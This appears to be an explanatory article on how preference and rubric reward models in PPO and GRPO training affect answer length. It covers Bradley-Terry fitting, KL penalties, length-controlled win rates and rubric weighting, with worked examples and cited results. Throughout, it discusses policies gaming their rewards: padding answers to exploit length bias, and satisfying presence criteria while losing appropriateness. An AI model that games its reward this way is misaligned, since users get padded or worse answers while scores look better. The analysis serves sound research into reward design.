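# Rubric and Preference Reward Models in PPO: Their Effect on Verbosity

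## Background: reward models, PPO and verbosity

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, usually in part with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning the probability distribution it defines over possible answers to a prompt.

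The reward can come from a preference reward model, a second network that learned to score answers from pairs in which somebody had picked the better one. It can also come from a rubric, a list of written criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the rubric case, in which a judge model checks the answer against each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of the standard algorithms for adjusting the policy, the model being trained, to earn more reward. Policies often write longer answers after such training, and the practical questions are how much of the extra length comes from the type of reward and whether it helps the reader.

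### From demonstrations to PPO

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage recipe that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This recipe is the usual reference point, and Lambert (2026) still treats it as canonical in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although current recipes add many more stages.

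Here are two candidate answers to the question "How long do I boil an egg?" Answer A is "Ten minutes for a hard yolk." Answer B is "Eggs are a versatile food, and the right time depends on your taste. Boil for six minutes for a soft yolk or ten for a hard one. Results may vary from stove to stove. Enjoy your egg!"

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. At this point the model can produce either answer about the egg. It has been trained on examples of answers, but not yet on judgments that one acceptable answer is better than another.

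In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a copy of a fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced so that it output a single score instead of text. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the gap in scores determines the probability of preference. The reward model learns nothing else from a labeler's choice. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

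PPO is the third stage. The policy receives a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), writes an answer to each, and gets one score for the whole answer. No labeler reads these answers during training, so nobody corrects the reward model if it has overrated answers like B.

PPO updates the policy using the advantage rather than the raw score. The advantage is the difference between the reward an answer earned and the reward that a separate network, the value model, predicted it would earn. Tokens (the words and word pieces that the model writes one at a time) become more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Lambert explains that PPO implementations commonly take one to four update steps on a batch of answers. At each step, they compare a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. "Clipping"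 keeps each policy update small by excluding a token from the update once the ratio of these probabilities has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, such as above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage.

### The objective and the KL penalty

The quantity that the third stage maximizes is usually written as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

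Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy, and π_ref a frozen copy of the policy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is computed by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the frozen copy, then averaging over the policy's own answers. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the frozen copy. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

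Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable if the policy drifts too far from them. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token for the first reason, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

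The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose A and B are equally likely at the start and the reward model scores B higher by 0.6. With β at 0.5, the best policy produces B about 3.3 times as often as A. With β at 0.1, it produces B about 400 times as often. PPO only approximates this solution, but it shifts probabilities in the same direction, so a modest difference in score can make one answer nearly certain to beat the other if the penalty is weak. Neither term in the objective depends explicitly on length, so length can matter only through the reward and the answers that the starting policy already tends to produce.

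Clipping and the KL penalty compare the policy with different earlier versions of itself. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with the version that generated the current batch. Thousands of small, clipped steps can still take the policy far from where it started, so the KL penalty discourages total drift by comparing the policy with its starting point.

Two other algorithms appear often in later results. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the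 rejected one.

Much rubric research uses GRPO. For example, *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on medical and scientific rubrics. Unlike PPO, standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and Lambert notes that many training setups for reasoning models now switch the penalty off. A change in response length under GRPO without the penalty is therefore weak evidence of how length would change under PPO with it, even if the reward is identical.

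### Three meanings of "implicit"

People often say that preference reward models use implicit criteria and rubric reward models use explicit ones. The same literature also uses "implicit" in at least two other technical senses that don't line up with this distinction.

The criteria behind preference data are implicit, meaning that nobody has stated them. The labeler who picked B may have valued the soft-yolk time, the friendly tone, or just the appearance of effort. The data record only the pick, so the reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of similar picks. A rubric lists its criteria, which might include "gives a time for a soft yolk" or, with a negative weight, "contains irrelevant remarks". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its reward with positive weights for desired properties and negative weights for undesired ones.

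The DPO literature uses "implicit" for a reward that is not computed separately from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy trained with DPO defines a reward, β·log(π/π_ref), which is high for an answer that training has made more likely. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model and contrast it with an "explicit" one, which has a dedicated output layer for the score. Their explicit model is the kind of preference reward model that PPO uses. The criteria are unstated in both models, since both can learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

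Razin and colleagues found that the DPO-style reward relies more on the particular tokens in an answer. It tends to rank answers less accurately after paraphrase or translation, but does as well or better when the subject changes, such as from chat to mathematics or code. This finding compares two ways of reading a score out of a network, so it isn't evidence that rubrics beat preference models.

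Rubric research uses "explicit" and "implicit" in a third sense. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes explicit aggregation, in which a judge model evaluates each criterion separately and a weighted formula combines the results, from implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole list and returns a single score. The criteria are written down in both cases, but with implicit aggregation nobody can see how the judge weighed them against each other or whether anything outside the list affected the score.

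### Length, length bias and verbosity

Answer B is longer than answer A, at 37 words to 6. Verbosity is length that adds nothing useful for the reader, so identifying it requires reading the answer as well as counting its words. The six-minute time for a soft yolk is useful to someone who had not said which yolk they wanted, but the remark about the versatility of eggs is not. Length bias is the tendency of a scorer, whether a person or a model, to rate longer answers higher when their quality is equal.

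A policy's answers can grow longer because they now contain things people need. Lambert's example is Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model trained with a reward model and PPO. Its average answer grew longer, and it also climbed ten places in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Lambert interprets this as a sign that the extra length helped. That is plausible, but the voters may simply like longer answers.

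In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 answers from Vicuna-7B to each of three creative writing prompts. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of these answers in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first. When the word counts differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. Saito and colleagues did not call this a bias on that evidence alone, because the longer answers might have been better.

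One test of verbosity bias used a dataset of conversations that people had compared. When the human had chosen the longer conversation, GPT-4 mostly agreed. When the human had chosen the shorter one, GPT-4 often still picked the longer, so agreement was low. On a measure of this disparity, where a higher number means more bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The test is much better than counting words, but it takes the human choice as the standard, and the humans in this dataset also leaned towards longer answers. It therefore measures how far a judge's preference for length departs from people's, but can't show how much of the human preference was justified.

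*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many queries have no well-defined expected length to measure an answer against. A cook with a pan on the stove and a beginner planning breakfast could type the same question about the egg but need answers of different lengths.

### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers often compare policies by win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's. Human judges are expensive, so the judge is commonly another language model. If that judge has a length bias, a training method that only pads answers will look like an improvement, and a comparison of two reward types will favour the one that led to longer answers.

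*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much asking for shorter or longer answers can change a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. In the version studied, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against its own answers by construction. When only the prompt was changed, its win rate fell to 22.9% if asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% if asked for as much detail as possible.

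Their remedy is a regression. They model the judge's choice as

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(\text{model term} + \phi\cdot\tanh(\Delta/s) + \text{instruction term}\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is a fitted weight. The instruction term allows for the fact that some prompts are harder than others. The tanh flattens out, so each further stretch of text counts for less. After fitting the model they set Δ to zero and average over the instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would have won had its answers been as long as the baseline's.

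For the baseline model, the adjustment narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. It narrowed the range much less for an older version of GPT-4, from 9.4–23.2% to 21.6–33.8%. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a shortened answer can leave out things the reader needed.

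The adjustment can also overcorrect. If a model wins more often on prompts where it writes more, the regression attributes those extra wins to length, even if useful content in the longer answers contributed to them. The adjusted figure can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that one 8-billion-parameter model moved between 23% and 29% on the length-controlled measure when only the requested length changed. Because the measure sets the difference in length to zero, it cannot show whether a policy's answers have become longer. Two policies with the same length-controlled win rate may differ twofold in answer length, so a claim about verbosity also needs the measured lengths.

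## Training a preference reward model, and how it learns to favour length

A preference reward model has to turn thousands of records of the form "the labeler chose B over A" into a score for any single answer. Most developers do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a positive strength p and assumes that an answer's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength:

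$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{p_B}{p_A + p_B}$$

An answer one and a half times as strong as its rival therefore wins 60% of the time. Strengths must be positive, but a network can output any number, so Lambert writes the strength as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_B) then gives

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B - r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

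Training looks for the network parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, that means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)$$

averaged over all pairs. The layer that outputs the score is usually linear and reads the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. Lambert adds that most developers go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

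The gradient shows what each pair teaches. The derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The first factor is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong. In the second factor, what the two answers share largely cancels out, so the update depends mainly on their differences, which almost always include length.

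*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the second factor also affects the size of the update. For the final linear layer, the gradient's size equals (1 − σ(d)) times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Among pairs with nearly the same d, the whole network's gradients also grew with that distance. The two answers were closest together on reasoning tasks, where a good and a bad answer may differ by one logical slip, and these pairs produced the smallest updates. Xie and colleagues did not test length, but if a large difference in length also puts two answers far apart, the reward model will learn from that difference faster than from a subtle error.

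### What the labels leave out

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves d, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 for an answer about taxes and 3 for an answer about eggs does not mean that the tax answer is better. By contrast, if a reward model is fitted by regression to ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, shifting its scores would change its errors.

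The constant makes no difference to the ideal policy under the KL-penalized objective, because rescaling the probabilities for each prompt cancels it. It does matter when comparing scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. When they subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but the selected answers were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The level of the score evidently carried some information about quality in those models, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain it.

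This complicates the most common measure of length bias, the correlation between score and length across a mix of prompts. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have higher scores overall, the correlation will be positive even if length never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

The labels also don't record the reason for each choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can exactly fit a set of preferences if and only if the log-odds of preference add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. A habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats can meet this condition, because it amounts to giving each answer a number. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the scores reflect a considered judgment of quality.

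### A worked example

Suppose that the two answers in every pair are equally good, that one is exactly 100 tokens longer, and that annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. Let the reward be w for every 100 tokens. Then d equals w when the annotator chose the longer answer and −w when the annotator chose the shorter one, so the average loss and its derivative are

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -0.6\log\sigma(w) - 0.4\log\sigma(-w), \qquad \mathcal{L}'(w) = \sigma(w) - 0.6$$

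The derivative is zero when σ(w) = 0.6, which gives w = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405. The fitted reward therefore rises by 0.405 for every 100 extra tokens. Collecting more pairs of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. If annotators had picked the longer answer 55% of the time, the increase would be 0.20, and at 70% it would be 0.85.

The fitted reward also applies to answers that no annotator compared. An answer 500 tokens longer than another scores 2.03 higher, and the model predicts that people would choose it 88% of the time. A real reward model is a large network, and its reward need not rise linearly with length, but nothing in these data indicates the length at which the reward should stop rising.

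A 60% preference for the longer answer could arise in different ways. All the annotators might lean slightly towards longer answers, or one in five might always pick the longer answer while the rest choose at random. The extra 100 tokens might also have been useful to one reader in five and made no difference to the others, in which case the answers were not equally good. All three cases produce the same reward of 0.405.

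### Length that only accompanies quality

Length can earn reward even if no annotator cares about it. Suppose annotators always choose the answer with the right boiling time for an egg, and the right answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs because people who know the subject tend to write more. A reward model that cannot judge boiling times can still predict 70% of the choices by scoring the longer answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. Real reward models fall somewhere between this one and a model that judges boiling times perfectly, which would gain nothing from using length.

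*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a case. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content and its length, but the simulated preference depends only on content. The reward is fitted using a noisy measure of content and the exact length, and it gives length a weight of about 0.53 when the true effect is zero. This happens because length supplies some of the information about quality that the noisy measure misses. The simulation uses linear regression on a preference score instead of Bradley-Terry pairs, but the same explanation applies to both.

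*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that traces a reward model's reliance on irrelevant features to an average preference for the features themselves, as in the 60% example, and to a correlation between the features and real quality, as in the 70% example. More careful annotators would reduce the first but not the second. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which studies a widely used set of training pairs from the developer Skywork, also describes surface cues that predict the chosen answer in that data. A reward model that learns such a cue is fitting its data correctly, but it can then reward a policy for producing the cue without the quality that accompanied it in the training data.

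### Length in preference datasets

The chosen answers in most preference datasets are somewhat longer than the rejected ones. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted the words in four such datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | mixed | 167 | 140 | +19% |
| LMSYS-Arena | people | 192 | 160 | +20% |
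| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | +13% |

GPT-4 labeled both the dataset with the largest gap and the one with the smallest, so the labeler alone does not determine the size of the effect. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why UltraFeedback's format biases are weaker. The explanation is plausible and relevant to rubrics, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

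*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer answers were slightly more likely to win in the human choices it analyzed, but that length alone could not effectively separate chosen answers from rejected ones. The averages above therefore do not mean that length decides most comparisons. A reward model trained on such data can use length to predict choices slightly better, but it needs other features to predict them well.

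### What current reward models have learned

The most informative recent test holds an answer's correctness fixed and changes its length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model attempt each of a set of questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, 100 times. For each question, they kept one correct answer (171 words on average) and one incorrect answer (184 words). They then had the same model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original correct answer or the expanded one.

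They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last two show the correlation between score and length on other tasks.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation across prompts (RewardBench 2) | Correlation within prompts (AlpacaEval) |
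|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias towards longer answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, so its 83.7% on the verbose versions reflects their length, or something else about the rewriting, far more than any ability to judge the mathematics. The four newer models show the opposite bias. AllenAI's model preferred the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% of the time after it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected. Some penalty for padding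 is reasonable, but not one large enough to make a wrong answer win. The rewriting may also have introduced awkward phrasing or small errors, so length may not account for the whole drop.

Across the prompts of RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, all five models gave higher scores to longer answers, including the four that marked down padded mathematics. The correlations are much weaker in the last column, which compares 64 answers to each prompt with one another. On the same AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 when Fein and colleagues pooled all the prompts and 0.10 when they looked within each prompt. Much of a pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between prompts, which don't affect which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

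*PiKa*, by Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), used the model listed in the table as Skywork-Llama-8B to score five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest of the five answers won 30.8% of the time, against the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between score and length was 0.31. Yin and colleagues conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the model's decisions. That is fair, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores, and the effect within a prompt may be smaller still because the figure is pooled across prompts. But the longest answer won about one and a half times as often as expected by chance, and a policy in training has many thousands of opportunities to find a small advantage like that.

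Results from other tasks vary as much. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to five reward models' choices on a task about utilitarian judgments. Each extra token raised the log-odds of an answer's winning by 0.07 to 0.14, far more than the 0.004 in the worked example. Yet the models' accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their ordinary accuracy, so length influenced their choices but explained little of their accuracy. In mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers. That comparison also pools different problems, and harder problems may have longer solutions with lower scores.

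### How little biased data it takes

The differences between these models suggest that the training data matter a great deal, and Zhang and colleagues tested this directly for formatting. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair containing the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the preferred one used the format. They trained a reward model on the mixture and had it choose between the answers in 200 new pairs that also differed only in the format. An unbiased model would choose the formatted version half the time.

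Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% biased data (about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61% with the smaller amount and to 88% with the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues made the bias unusually easy to learn by removing every example that might have contradicted it. Nobody can do the same with length, because every answer has a length. A hundred pairs that favour longer answers would compete with the thousands of ordinary pairs in which the shorter answer won. The result shows how quickly a reward model learns a consistent cue when nothing contradicts it, but the same numbers should not be applied to length.

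Natural data can have a similar effect, because a reward model can turn a slight skew in the data into a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues also tested FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the RLHFlow collection. Bold text appears in 2.4% of the chosen answers in that collection and 1.7% of the rejected ones, yet FsfairX scored the bold version of an otherwise identical answer higher 95.5% of the time. Emojis are slightly rarer among the chosen answers, and FsfairX scored the version with emojis higher only 15% of the time.

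### Recovering the unstated criteria

Tests like these find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead searched for a written rubric that would lead a judge model to make the same choices as a given preference reward model. A language model proposes rubrics, and the judge applies each one to pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge's preference probabilities closest to the reward model's.

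They did this for two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' model gave credit for concrete results such as code and lists, and for suggesting improvements that nobody had asked for, which tends to make answers longer. According to the same rubric, the model may also penalize overly verbose answers when a direct fix is clear. The rubric for the experts' model was much stricter about length. Its criteria included "proportional length" and "minimal extras", lower marks for menus of options, and a preference for refusals of under 60 words.

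A reward model trained on preferences can therefore favour brevity if the people who supplied the preferences valued it. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their tastes may not explain the whole contrast. The rubrics are approximate too. For the ordinary users' model, the best ones reached about 76% accuracy on pairs held out of the search, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to people's choices. That leaves roughly a quarter of the choices unexplained, and a preference for length could account for some of them without appearing in the rubric.

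## Building a rubric reward: criteria, scoring and weights

A developer can write the criteria first and compute the reward from them, instead of recovering criteria from a trained reward model. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of this research, lists as an advantage of rubrics that researchers can inspect the items and revise them or their weights. The developer also has to choose a verifier (the model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion) and a way to combine its verdicts. Each of these choices affects how much reward a longer answer can get.

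### Writing the criteria

The criteria can be the same for every prompt or specific to each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical and science questions. The fixed list had four equally weighted criteria: the answer is correct, covers the essential parts of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. For the specific rubrics, a stronger model read each question with a reference answer and wrote an average of about 7.5 criteria.

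Most of these items are presence criteria, which an answer satisfies by including something. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, 4 for explaining why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, and 3 for showing the calculation. An answer satisfies an absence criterion, such as "contains no irrelevant material", by leaving something out.

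Conciseness makes up a quarter of the reward in the fixed list and much less in the specific rubrics. The instructions for writing the specific rubrics suggest an optional conciseness item, and only "if brevity is valued". In training, optional items had a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for important items and 1.0 for essential ones. A conciseness item would therefore make up about 5% of the total weight in a medical rubric with an average mix of items.

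Policies trained on the fixed list scored lower. *Rubrics as Rewards* attributes this to generic criteria that miss what a particular prompt requires and the common mistakes in answering it. This explanation is convincing for medical facts, but HealthBench, the medical test, also grades answers against detailed criteria written by physicians, so it resembles the specific rubrics and may undervalue brevity in the same way.

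A criterion with a negative weight can still encourage extra material. The model that writes the medical rubrics is instructed to begin each "pitfall" item with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". An item that deducts a point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection works as a presence criterion, because adding a sentence about that risk avoids the deduction. Pitfalls made up about 13% of the medical items. Removing them made no difference to the HealthBench score in one test (37.2% either way), perhaps because it is hard for one model to predict another's mistakes.

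### Choosing a verifier

A verifier usually takes the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models judge narrow statements, such as whether a response contains an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy. Accuracy still depended heavily on the verifier's size. The mean on such statements rose from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4.

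Running a large verifier during training takes a lot of compute. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 32 answers to each of 64 prompts, so every training step needed 2,048 calls to the judge. To reduce the compute needed for judging, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear classifier on the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o's verdicts as labels. Using this classifier as the reward in GRPO raised a policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

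Xie and colleagues also checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by importance. The disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Relevance is a similarly soft quality, so a verifier is probably less reliable on "no irrelevant material" than on "gives a time for a soft yolk".

### Combining the scores

The usual formula is a normalized weighted sum:

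$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the maximum reward is the same for long and short rubrics.

A developer can instead describe a fault and give it a negative weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses this version:

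$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

Only positive weights count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. The clip turns any negative result into 0, so further faults don't lower the score of an answer already at 0.

Both formulas treat the rubric as an unordered checklist. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that this ignores dependencies between criteria. An answer could earn points for explaining a boiling time even though the time is wrong.

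### A 13-point example

Suppose the rubric for the egg question has three presence criteria: a correct time for a hard yolk (5 points), a correct time for a soft yolk (3) and advice to cool the egg in cold water (3). An absence criterion, "no irrelevant material", is worth 2, for a total of 13 points. The short answer gives only the two times. The padded answer adds the cooling advice and several remarks about the versatility of eggs.

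| Answer | Hard yolk (5) | Soft yolk (3) | Cooling (3) | Nothing irrelevant (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Padded | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| Complete, without padding | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13/13 = 1.00 |

The padded answer beats the short one because the cooling advice earns 3 points and the padding loses only 2. If the absence weight is a, the short answer earns 8 + a points and the padded answer earns 11, so they tie at a = 3 and the short answer wins if a is larger. A criterion that describes the fault and has a weight of −2 gives the same order, with 8/11 for the short answer and 9/11 for the padded one.

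Under this rubric, the best answer is complete and has no padding, and an irrelevant remark that satisfies no other criterion can only lose points. But the policy normally sees the prompt and not the rubric, so it cannot be sure which items will count, and each extra remark is another chance to meet one. The verdict on irrelevant material is also yes or no, so after the first irrelevant remark, further ones lose no more points.

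The stated weight may also overstate a criterion's influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that the effective weight is the stated weight multiplied by the "reward gain", which is the verifier's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that do not. If the verifier passes 90% of answers without irrelevant material but also 40% of padded ones, the gain is 0.5, and a weight of 2 on the absence of such material has an average effect of 1 point. If the verifier judged the other items perfectly, the weight would have to be 6 instead of 3 for the short and padded answers to score the same on average.

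In practice, gains vary between criteria. With Mistral-7B as the verifier and yes-or-no scores, the average gain was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when the rescaling used the true labels. For the verifier's raw scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gain also magnifies its noise. Rounding the raw scores to yes or no did far more harm, reducing the share to 31.4% because many answers then tied.

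Graded scores avoid some of those ties. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that are a matter of degree. Grading a criterion that checks for the absence of stray remarks would also let a verifier distinguish a response with one such remark from a response with many.

### Letting a judge combine the items

The alternative to a formula is to show a judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested both, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Policies trained either way outscored the untrained model and its instruction-tuned version, and those trained on the judge's single score did best overall. This method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes fixed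 weights as more controllable but brittle.

A further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts shows how much the rubric contributed when the judge combined the criteria into one score. Policies scored 35.9% with rubrics written from reference answers, 34.8% with rubrics written by people, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers. They scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric. But they scored 31.7% when the judge had no rubric and compared each answer with the reference, so much of the gain came from the information in the reference answer.

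*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the medical criteria the same and changed only how they were combined. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and no KL penalty, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on prompt-specific criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

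| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Judge gives a single score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing the decisive recommendation by earning points on easier criteria. The two other methods limit this, and both recovered some of the lost appropriateness, though neither came close to the untrained model. The judge's single score also helped in dialogue, but in science, where the criteria require actual derivations, it recovered at most 3.2 points.

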